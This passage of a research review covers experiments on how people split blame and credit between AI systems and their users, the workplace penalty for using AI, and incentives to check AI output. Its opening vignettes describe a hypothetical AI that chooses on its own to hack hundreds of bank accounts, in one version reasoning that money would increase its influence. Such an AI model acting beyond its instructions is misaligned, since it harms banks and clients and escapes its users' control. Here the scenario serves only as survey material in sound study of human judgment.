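The experiments about the hacked bank are the work of Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI assistant. The AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how far Henry and the AI had each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened. Every rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so people could blame the AI more without blaming Henry less. In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

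| What happened | Blame: Henry | Blame: AI | Cause: Henry | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Henry told the AI to make money quickly, and it chose to hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Henry only talked about his plans, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

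When the AI chose the means, Henry received 37 points less blame and the AI received 26 points more. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

Henry's intent changes along with the AI's autonomy, so these results don't establish that blame follows autonomy. In the top row, he is "a malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the middle row he makes a vague request and means no harm. In the path model of blame, that difference alone moves him from the intentional branch to the unintentional one, so participants might have blamed him much less even if the AI had been no more autonomous.

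Henry's 49 points in the bottom row are also hard to explain. He gives the AI no instructions and just tells it that he has promising political ideas and wants to raise money for a campaign. The AI works out by itself that money would increase its influence. On the path model he should get almost no blame, since hardly anyone would expect that conversation to lead to a bank robbery. Yet participants rated his ability to foresee the losses at 41, so at least some of them seem to think that people who confide in a powerful AI should expect trouble. The average may also combine very different opinions, since the standard deviation of Henry's blame was 35 points in a smaller experiment using the vague request.

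Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for a new group of participants. The AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Putting the two experiments together shows how much blame people assign to a human and to an AI for doing the same thing:

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 | 29 |
| Obeyed an order to hack | 87 | 47 | 40 |
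| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Received that request and chose to hack | 94 | 74 | 20 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was largest when the agent obeyed an order and smallest when it chose the crime freely. Following orders is a poor excuse for a person, who can refuse, but participants seem to have largely accepted it for an AI. This is better evidence that autonomy matters than the three original versions provide, because the order is equally criminal whether a human or an AI carries it out. It isn't decisive, because humans and AIs differ in many other ways and different groups of people rated them.

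In the next experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the crime, the company had found in testing that its AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with the vague request, the company had skipped the tests, and Henry had left the AI unsupervised. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses in both versions. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of Henry. The drop was significant in the version with the vague request, even though leaving the AI unsupervised gave people an extra reason to blame him. The developer had behaved badly in both versions, and a careful developer might not have reduced Henry's blame as much.

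The last experiment described the same AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the request was vague, Henry's blame fell from 50 to 28, while the model got 70 points and the tool 79. When Henry ordered the crime, splitting the AI did not significantly change his blame. Participants rated Henry and each component separately, so they could blame the extra component without taking points from Henry. They may have felt that there was less left to explain.

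People may misjudge which component failed. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) watched 26 people play a naval strategy game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defense. After losing, players tended to blame one adviser and change their strategy in ways that had little to do with why they lost. The study is small, but it is one of the few in which people judged AIs they had worked with.

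### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Researchers were getting conflicting results well before 2026. Those experiments were mostly about cars, robots and art, and were run when few people had used an AI that could do much by itself, so they are more useful for understanding how people reason than for estimating how much people would blame an AI today.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. One drove, and the other monitored and could take over. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When the driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it, people blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was driving.

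People also blamed the machine less when a human was involved. A machine that drove badly received 68 out of 100 points of blame when another machine monitored it, but 57 for the same mistake when the monitor was human. A preprint of the study, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that people considered humans and machines equally competent, so they weren't holding the human to a higher standard of skill.

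The size of this effect is uncertain. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two experiments, but less than 3 points higher in the last and largest, which had 2,000 people. The ratings also average blame with causal responsibility, and average the car with the company that made it. The direction of the effect may also depend on the situation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

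In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who spreads a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. In some versions many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect". People usually blame a human more when the outcome is bad, as in the experiment about Jenny the welder.

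They suggest that when somebody gets hurt, people want a human who can answer for it, so they look for one instead of blaming the robot, and that they have no need to do this when nobody gets hurt. This would also explain why people blamed the machine less when a human monitored it in Awad and colleagues' experiments. But the inverse outcome effect is only barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The evidence is stronger that people blamed the robot less than the human or the company when harm occurred. Participants rated only Jarvis, so we don't know whether they shifted the blame to the farming company that used the robot.

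*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) let participants blame an AI, its developer and its user separately. In its three studies, with 1,153 participants, an AI rejected a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. Participants blamed both the developer and the user heavily, though the user was a company or a hospital, which people may be readier to blame than an individual. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, blame rose most for the developer. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people match blame to control, since the developer builds the AI and the hospital decides how to use it.

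Participants who mentioned the developer or user when they explained their ratings blamed the AI less. Those who said that it had only followed its programming blamed it about 1 point less on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that people excuse an AI once they think of the humans behind it, but it isn't strong evidence that thinking of them reduces blame, because someone who has just given an AI a low rating and has to explain why will naturally mention its programmers. Lima and colleagues also tried to change how autonomous participants thought the AI was, by telling some of them that it had learned whom to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed their view of its autonomy and didn't significantly affect blame.

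In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI-made artwork either as the work of an artist using AI as a tool or as the work of an AI artist with human-like qualities. Participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided money among the people involved, they also gave the technologist a larger share and the human artist a smaller one. Making an AI seem more autonomous can therefore reduce the credit its user gets and increase the credit its maker gets.

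The shift was about the same when the artwork sold at a prestigious auction as when it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Credit and blame fell by about the same amount, so the asymmetry in the formula was around zero. The artist used AI in both descriptions, however, so this is the effect of making the AI seem more autonomous, not the effect of using AI. Epstein and colleagues made the AI artist act more independently and also described it in more human-like language, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

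*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) offers some evidence on whether an AI attracts more blame when it seems human-like. In this preregistered study, 746 people judged a driver whose car had an AI assistant. Whether the assistant spoke its advice or vibrated the steering wheel made no difference to how responsible anyone seemed. A human-like voice alone may not be enough to attract blame. Participants described the assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible.

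Longin and colleagues varied whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed, so the formula can be applied to their results. They measured responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100, and the figures here are halved to match the Robin study. An active assistant lowered the driver's responsibility by about 22 points when the driver avoided a crash and by about 14 when the driver crashed. The asymmetry is about 8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 15), compared with 30 for American participants who read about Robin. More importantly, the driver lost blame as well as credit, which should not happen if Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument is right.

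On the halved scale, participants rated the assistant 43 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for an actual one. One possible reason is that the scenarios differed in whether the assistant's warning prevented the crash. An assistant that warns a driver who crashes anyway may have done nothing wrong.

A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary mechanical warning system. People rated the driver about 8 points less responsible for a crash when the mechanical system was active. This difference was not significant in the main statistical model, but it was more than half the size of the effect with AI. Longin and colleagues therefore go a bit far in concluding that people share responsibility only with AI. Anything that helps a driver may reduce the driver's responsibility a little, even if people wouldn't blame the device itself.

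### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared blame for a person with an AI partner to blame for a person with a human partner, while Carro and Lagnado compared blame for the person to blame for the AI. People could blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than they would if a colleague had done the AI's part.

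The story of Adam and Ben gives a rough check on this. Adam got about 46% of the blame for ordering the attack. Henry, who ordered an AI to hack a bank, got 65% of the total that participants gave to him and the AI. The person giving the order therefore got a share about 19 points larger when the order went to a machine instead of a person, which is the same direction as in the lending experiments. The size of the difference doesn't mean much, because the crimes and scales are different.

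But this can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons of the same kind still gave opposite results. In the lending experiments, observers gave the employee about 64% of the responsibility and the AI 36%. When Henry made his vague request, he got only 40% of the blame and the AI got 60%.

The shared slider doesn't explain the result either. It forces people to take from the AI whatever they give to the person, but Awad and colleagues used separate ratings and still found more blame for humans when both drivers erred. Carro and Lagnado also used separate ratings, and whether Henry or the AI received more blame depended on the story. A shared slider does make every change look like a transfer. Henry's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the crime, but the AI's rose by only 26, and a shared slider would have hidden the difference.

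The best explanation is probably what people know about who did wrong:

| Story | What participants knew | Who got more |
|---|---|---|
| Loan team, judged by observers | The team erred, but not which partner | The person |
| Car with shared control | Only one driver erred | Whoever erred |
| Car with shared control | Both drivers erred | The person |
| Hacked bank | Henry ordered the crime and the AI carried it out | The person |
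| Hacked bank | Henry made an innocent request and the AI chose the crime | The AI |
| Hacked bank, roles swapped | The AI ordered the crime and a person carried it out | The person |

If only the person or only the AI clearly did wrong, people mostly blame whichever one did. If both did, or nobody can tell, they tend to blame the human more. This rule fits all six rows, but it comes from those same results, so somebody should test it on new ones. Researchers could easily do this in the lending experiments by telling some participants that the AI made the error and others that the employee did.

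Autonomy still matters, though less directly than Nyilasy and colleagues suggest. It affects whether people see an AI as capable of doing wrong, which is why they excuse it for obeying an order and blame it for choosing a crime. More autonomy than that seems to add little. The AI's blame was 74 when it chose only the means and 73 when it also chose the goal, both well below the top of the scale. Henry's intentions were harmless in both versions, which explains why his blame didn't change either. To separate the effects of autonomy and intention, researchers would need one version in which Henry hopes for a crime but leaves the method to the AI, and another in which he innocently orders something that turns out to be harmful. None of these experiments includes either version.

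Blame assigned to developers can't explain the main disagreement, because neither the lending experiments nor the original versions of Henry's story asked people to rate a developer. Including a developer does affect how much blame is left for the user. Participants in the lending experiments could divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI, so some of what they gave the employee may have belonged to the bank or the company that sold it the AI. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI from the list of parties to blame, mock jurors often moved its share to the user or the victim.

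The rule about known wrongdoing would also explain why Robin kept the blame in the Robin study, where Robin and the LLM had both visibly failed. A user who checks carefully and is still misled is more like Henry in the version where he made an innocent request, so people would probably shift much of the blame to the AI or its developer. If so, the credit–blame asymmetry is mainly a problem for careless users and careful users who can't show that they were careful.

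## Experiments on pay, trust and disclosure at work

Participants took nearly 25 points of credit from Robin by moving a slider, and nobody lost anything as a result. At work, credit can lead to bonuses, job offers and a manager's trust. Researchers have begun to test whether people who use AI lose these benefits too, in some cases with real money. Their experiments mostly concern work that is good or at least acceptable, so they test whether credit falls but not whether blame stays the same.

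### Lower pay for the same work

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 people. In the first, participants imagined running a small business that usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer agreed to make a social media ad and estimated that it would take an hour. Half the participants also read that the designer had asked their permission to use an AI system and that they had given it. On average, those participants offered $33 and the others offered $47.

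Kim and colleagues then tried other jobs and kinds of payment, and the cuts ranged from about a quarter to nearly a half:

| Payment | Without AI | With AI | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to a designer for an ad | $47 | $33 | 30% |
| Bonus for a freelance designer | $27 | $15 | 44% |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 | 48% |
| Bonus for an in-house web designer | $106 | $79 | 25% |
| Real bonus, $1 divided among four workers | $0.65 | $0.35 | 46% |
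| Real bonus of up to $5 for one worker | $3.27 | $2.28 | 30% |

The last two rows are the most important, because real people received the money. Kim and colleagues had 60 gig workers write short posts promoting a coffee maker, some with ChatGPT and some without, and picked four posts of similar length and quality. They randomly labeled two of the four as the work of AI users, then asked 140 "managers" to divide a $1 bonus among the four workers. The two workers labeled as AI users got 35 cents between them.

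That study probably exaggerates the penalty, because managers saw four similar posts side by side with labels drawing attention to AI, and giving one worker more meant giving another less. The final study removed both problems by showing each of 505 managers a single post. The AI label still cost the worker 99 cents (95% confidence interval about $0.72 to $1.26).

This cut matches the one in the first imaginary story in percentage terms, but it was about half as large relative to how much people's answers varied (0.65 standard deviations against 1.23). The researchers paid the bonuses themselves, so managers had no budget to protect and no future work to lose. A real employer might care more about results and less about who deserves what.

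Kim and colleagues think people cut AI users' pay because they believe AI users deserve less credit. In two of the studies, participants rated how much credit the designer deserved. Those ratings statistically accounted for about $6 of an $11 cut in one study and $23 of a $27 cut in the other. But participants rated credit after setting the payment, so some may have given low ratings to justify a low payment.

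Some of the pay cut may also have little to do with credit. A client can expect AI-assisted design to be cheap, as machine-made furniture is, without thinking less of the designer. This explanation is most plausible in the studies where participants set the price before the work began, and less plausible for a bonus paid afterward.

A contract protected the designer's pay somewhat. Some participants read that the company had usually paid $100 bonuses for extra tasks, and others read that the designer's contract required them. The part of the cut due to lower credit was about $27 without the contract requirement and $17 with it. The difference is only just significant (confidence interval $0.37 to $20.49), so the size of the protection is very uncertain. If it is real, freelancers and people who depend on discretionary bonuses have the most to lose from admitting that they used AI.

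In another study, participants offered $49 to a designer working alone, $35 to one using AI and $54 to one working with a second designer. This seems to contradict Jago and Carroll, who found that people gave producers *more* credit for work done with an algorithm than with a human helper. The most likely explanation is that participants expected the $54 to pay for two people. If so, the study shows that people don't penalize every kind of help, but not whether AI or human help leaves the producer with more credit.

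### Paying to punish AI users

A manager who gives a small bonus may not feel generous. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would do something harsher and give up their own money to take money from an AI user.

Workers counted emojis in five grids, earning 20p for each right answer. Some could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 people, recruited to represent the British population, each received 40p that they could keep or spend on destroying a worker's bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p of the bonus, and they gained nothing by it.

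On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the LLM on all five grids, paying about 7p to do so. AI use can't account for the whole 36%, since some people in games like this destroy money for no apparent reason. Participants also destroyed more as the worker's use of the LLM increased, which is stronger evidence that AI use mattered. But each participant judged 13 cases that differed only in whether and how workers had used the LLM, which may have suggested to them that LLM use ought to matter.

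### Trust, reputation and hiring

The largest loss comes from a study of trust by Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman in *The Leadership Quarterly*. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, it consists of five economic games and a field study of academic advisers assessing graduate students' work. In the games, participants decided whether to rely on someone else, and the decision affected how much real money they earned. The first two games had 392 and 601 participants.

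In one experiment, managers trusted an employee 68% of the time when the employee had worked alone. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the figure was 24% for employees who had used AI. This 44-point drop is very large, but it comes from only one of six experiments and may not be typical of them. Tangermann adds that using AI hurts people's chances of promotion, which is a plausible guess, but the games in these experiments measured trust, not promotion.

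Trust also differs from credit, because it is about whether to rely on someone from now on. A manager can think an employee worked hard on an LLM-assisted report and still hesitate to bet money on it because LLMs make things up.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on reputation with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from an AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI user as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than either of the others. The employee's age, gender and job made no difference. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

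Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, did find such differences when they asked reviewers to judge an engineer's code. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. People may rely more on stereotypes when judging someone in a particular profession than when reading about employees in general, though that is only a guess.

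Disclosing AI use also lowers trust, as *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The Eller College of Management's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes examples from the study, including an instructor who grades with AI and a job applicant who admits that AI wrote the cover letter. Trust still fell when disclosure was mandatory and when it was worded differently.

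Employees also judge supervisors less favorably for relying heavily on AI. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 95% of employees found a supervisor's messages professional when AI had helped only a little, compared with 69–73% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily.

The judges in most of these studies had nothing to lose by being unfair, but those in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) could lose pay. Almog hired freelancers on Upwork to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations, then rehired some of them to rate one another. The raters saw each worker's accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Their pay depended on how accurate their partner would be in another session with the same AI, so they had good reason to care only about accuracy. They still penalized workers slightly more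 for switching to the AI's answer three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

### Effort, quality or dishonesty?

People might penalize AI users because they see less effort, because they expect worse work, or because they suspect dishonesty. The second reason can be perfectly sensible, so it matters whether an experiment holds quality constant:

| Experiment | What the judges knew | Was quality constant? |
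|---|---|---|
| Niszczota and Grützner | The worker had a perfect score | Yes |
| Almog | The worker's accuracy | Varied, but judges could see it |
| Kim and colleagues, real bonuses | They read the post, which had a random label | Yes, but judges might read it differently |
| Acar and colleagues | They reviewed identical code | Yes, but judges might read it differently |
| Reif and colleagues, ratings | A short description of the employee | No work to judge |
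| Meyers, Briker and Bigman, trust games | Whether the employee had used AI | No, judges did not assess quality |

The same work can look worse with an AI label. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated advice written by ChatGPT as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. Labels lowered ratings of the stories and paintings in the earlier experiments only slightly, if at all. Doubts about reliability may matter more for advice because readers have to act on it. A manager reading a coffee advertisement could have had similar doubts.

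People destroyed the bonuses even of workers with perfect scores, so doubts about quality can't explain their behavior. Suspicion of dishonesty can't explain all of it either, because the workers were allowed to use the LLM and participants saw their actual use in half the LLM cases. The remaining explanation is that these workers earned the same money with less effort. Participants may have believed the workers deserved less, or they may have resented an easy advantage. Either motive would produce the same behavior, and Niszczota and Grützner don't separate the two.

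The same experiment also provides the clearest evidence that people are suspicious of workers who say they did not use AI. For some workers, participants saw only what the worker had reported about using the LLM. They destroyed more of the bonus of workers who said they had not used it than of workers who had verifiably not used it. The pattern reversed at high levels of use. Workers who reported heavy use lost less than workers whose heavy use participants could see for themselves, so honesty seems to have softened the punishment.

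Schilke and Reimann similarly found that AI users lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. But suspicion can't fully explain the results of the workplace studies. The graphic designer in the first pay study openly asked for permission before starting and still got 30% less.

Another explanation, from Schilke and Reimann, is that people see AI use as less legitimate, meaning that it doesn't fit their idea of how someone in that role should work. This overlaps with the effort explanation, because many people think a teacher ought to spend an evening on grading. But the two lead to different predictions if an employer makes AI use part of the job, because that makes using AI more legitimate without adding effort to the work.

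Judges probably penalize a worker even if all they see is less effort or a less deserved reward. Doubts about quality and honesty add to the penalty when judges can't inspect the work or verify what the worker did. This fits the role that Porsdam Mann and colleagues give to effort.

### When the penalty shrinks or reverses

The employer's policy makes a difference. Blizovsky reports that in Meyers and colleagues' research, managers trusted AI users less even when the organization allowed AI, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the organization explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann describes the penalty as persisting even where employers encourage AI. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a gap can shrink below statistical significance without disappearing. In both, permission alone apparently does not remove the penalty, which is consistent with the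 case of the designer who got permission and still lost 30%.

The judge's own use of AI seems to matter even more. In the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users.

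This is one of the few results where the penalty reverses, and it suggests the penalty could fade as more managers use AI. But Reif and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to be AI users, and frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being more optimistic about technology. They may also just prefer people like themselves.

The penalty for using AI also depends on the task. In Reif and colleagues' last experiment, 1,006 participants judged candidates for jobs such as handwriting notes or sending personalized emails. The penalty was largest for manual tasks. For digital tasks that suited AI, participants rated AI users as slightly better suited than non-users. These ratings measured fit for the job, so they don't show that AI users would get full credit for the emails.

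Other findings suggest that familiarity will not solve the problem. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty was stronger among younger participants, the opposite of what one would expect if it came mainly from older people's unease with new technology.

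Knowing the worker may not reduce the penalty much either. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone with an established reputation, since participants in these studies were judging strangers. In one of the pay studies, some participants imagined that they had worked with the designer for four years. They paid the designer a little more overall than other participants did, but AI use still cut the payment from $53 to $40. However, they had only imagined the relationship, and a real manager would remember what the designer could do without AI.

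Employees who use AI may be rewarded less for better results. Kim and colleagues told 401 participants that their employees had become slightly more productive. When AI wasn't mentioned, 79% would have raised the employees' pay, compared with 52% when participants were told that most of the improvement came from AI tools they had provided. Participants weren't told how hard the employees had worked to learn the tools.

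Explaining exactly what the AI did may help, but the evidence is mixed. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the pay studies, has combined 13 studies covering many jobs. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports his conclusion that managers assume the AI did most of the work unless they hear otherwise. He recommends that workers keep control of the core task and explain exactly what they did. But in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, readers' trust in news articles fell after a detailed disclosure and not after a one-line one. That study had only 40 participants, and its disclosures described how AI was used in the journalism, so they may have drawn more attention to the AI than to the journalist's own work.

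### Hiding AI use

If disclosing AI use lowers pay and trust, people have a reason not to disclose it. In the last pay study, managers who heard nothing about AI paid 99 cents more than managers who heard that the worker had used it, so a worker who used AI without saying so would have earned more.

Most of the evidence that people hide their use of AI comes from what they say they would do, so it doesn't show how many have actually hidden it. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and more replaceable, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about it. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which half of adults said they would publish such work without disclosing AI's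 role, even though they thought other people should disclose it.

Surveys of past use have the opposite problem, because people who hide AI use from a boss may also hide it from a researcher. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues that found people underreport their AI use even in a university survey, where little is at stake. Survey figures for both AI use and concealment are therefore probably too low.

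Almog's main experiment measured the behavior of 450 freelancers, who each earned $10 for categorizing images. An HR specialist's ratings helped decide which 30% would get an offer to do the job again for $20. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers whose AI use was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose AI use was not. They were also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They followed good advice less often and were no better at choosing when to follow the AI.

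Almog's experiment shows that people will give up some accuracy, and with it some chance of better-paid work, to avoid looking dependent on AI. This differs from concealment, because the workers couldn't hide what they did. They gave up accuracy even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong track records didn't reduce this behavior either.

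Almog also tested what the workers feared by having them choose, after the task, whether their public feedback on Upwork should emphasize effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Observers tend to see AI users as lazy, but these workers worried more about seeming unable to think for themselves. The difference may come from the task, since sorting images takes little effort.

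Hiding AI use also has risks. Employees can often recognize AI-written messages, according to the University of Florida, and being found out damages trust more than disclosing it does. The money-burning experiment showed that people may not believe a denial even when it is true. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers that links workers' mistrust of their organization to less openness about AI use.

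Requiring disclosure can discourage people from using AI. An engineering executive at Adidas, Thomas Prommer, told reporters that his engineers stopped using AI when they had to credit it, and that crediting the outcome instead of the tool worked better. This is only an anecdote, but it matches what Almog's freelancers did. The Next Web also describes Deepak, an IT developer in India who openly credited his coding agents until his managers assumed the agents had done all his good work. He thinks this stalled a promotion, and he still has to check everything the agents write.

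## How shared responsibility changes the incentive to check AI work

Whether people keep checking what their AI writes depends partly on what they gain by checking. If using AI lowers the credit they get for a good result, or shifts some of the blame for a bad one to the AI, they gain less by catching an error.

### A simple model

Some simple algebra shows how large this effect could be. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

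A worker who does a task unaided succeeds with probability p₀ and earns credit c, or fails and gets blame b. With AI, the worker succeeds with probability p₁ but earns only c − d, where d is the credit reduction. The blame for failing stays the same. On average, the worker's reputation changes by:

- p₀c − (1 − p₀)b without AI
- p₁(c − d) − (1 − p₁)b with AI

The second amount is larger only if (p₁ − p₀)(c + b) > p₁d. The left side is what the worker gains by failing less often, and the right side is the credit the worker can expect to lose by using AI.

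Suppose c = 70, b = 85, p₀ = 0.80 and d = 25, which is close to what Robin lost in the US for using the standard LLM. AI then improves the worker's reputation only if p₁ is above 0.80 × 155 ÷ 130, or about 0.954. AI would have to cut the failure rate from 20% to less than 5%. An AI that halved the failure rate would greatly help the employer but leave the worker with a worse reputation (32 points on average instead of 39).

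Good workers have the most to lose from being seen using an AI. With these numbers, anyone who succeeds more than 84% of the time unaided is better off not being seen using one, even if it never makes a mistake, because the credit they would lose outweighs the little blame they would avoid.

The model also gives the reward for preventing an error, which is the difference between getting credit and getting blame:

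| Situation | Credit for success | Blame for failure | Reward for preventing an error | Success rate needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70 | 85 | 155 | – |
| AI, used openly | 45 | 85 | 130 | 0.954 |
| AI, used openly, takes a fifth of the blame | 45 | 68 | 113 | 0.947 |
| AI, hidden | 70 | 85 | 155 | 0.800 |
| AI, used openly, and the employer rewards it | 80 | 85 | 165 | 0.752 |

Moving a fifth of the blame to the AI hardly affects whether using it is worthwhile, but it reduces the reward for preventing an error by another 17 points. Shared blame should therefore affect how carefully people check AI work more than how many people use AI.

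If the worker can hide the AI, any improvement over 80% is enough. Hiding also keeps the reward for preventing an error at 155, which is awkward for anyone who wants people to disclose AI use so that they will be more careful. (The model assumes that nobody finds out.)

The last row covers workplaces where workers gain credit for using AI instead of losing it. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, which draws on 50 interviews, describes managers who write a draft themselves and pretend an AI wrote it because their bosses want to see AI working. If using AI earns 10 extra points of credit, a worker gains from using it even when it fails more often than they do.

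The model's biggest omission is the time AI saves. With these numbers, if the worker values that time at 20 points, it cancels the whole penalty, and AI only has to do as well as the worker. This is probably why so many people use AI openly even though it hurts their reputation.

People can also delegate too much to AI because it saves them time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is about AI that does well on some tasks and badly on similar-looking ones. In this model, a worker who delegates without checking saves effort while the organization bears the consequences of errors, so the worker delegates some tasks that the organization would prefer people to do. This set of tasks grows as the AI becomes more uneven, because the same benchmark score then means lower reliability in everyday use.

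The simple model also adds points of credit to points of blame, although they come from different scales, and it treats blame as fixed. If observers are as lenient toward careful AI users as Kovacevic and colleagues' results suggest, a user who can prove that they checked would face less than 85 points of blame for an error they missed, and so would have a second reason to check.

### When a check is worth the effort

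Suppose that 5% of an AI's drafts contain a serious error and that a careful check finds 80% of those errors, so checking prevents a failure in 4% of cases. Checking is then worth 6.2 points to a user who hides their use of the AI, 5.2 to one who uses it openly, and 4.5 to one who uses it openly and shares a fifth of the blame with it. If checking takes 5 points' worth of effort, only the user who shares the blame skips it.

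The AI's reliability matters far more than who gets the blame. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the check is worth about 1 point to the open user, who will skip it. To make it worth 5 points again, the reward for preventing an error would have to rise from 130 to 625. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a more formal model in which the pay needed to keep people checking also rises sharply as AI improves. A sensible employer in that model may delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

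Small differences in how well people find errors can also have large effects. In the example where 5% of drafts contain errors, checking is worthwhile for anyone who finds at least 77% of them. Someone who would find 78% therefore checks every draft and lets errors through in about 1% of them, while someone who would find 76% doesn't check at all and lets errors through in 5%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of how workers decide what to delegate and verify, and it has the same kind of sudden switch. In that model, AI amplifies workers who are good at verifying, while others delegate too much and check too little, even when AI raises the basic success rate.

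The workers in these models skip checks because their own stake is too small, not because they are lazy or biased. They do so even when an error would lose the organization far more than 130 points. Training people to trust AI less wouldn't fix that, although it might help real workers, who can misjudge how often AI fails.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

The model predicts that people check less carefully when they bear less of the responsibility. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured both responsibility and checking in an experiment with managers in human resources and finance.

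Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers. About 31% said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents (programs that can act on their own) on its organization or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the researchers analyzed the 813 who passed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions and those in finance got budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues randomly varied what they told managers about who had drafted them:

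- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart
- Alex, a human employee in the same position

Wiles and colleagues expected managers to feel that they were signing off on their own work when the AI was labeled a tool, as they would with a spreadsheet, and that they were supervising somebody else's work when it was labeled an employee. But nobody can discipline an AI employee. One manager they interviewed said of its mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

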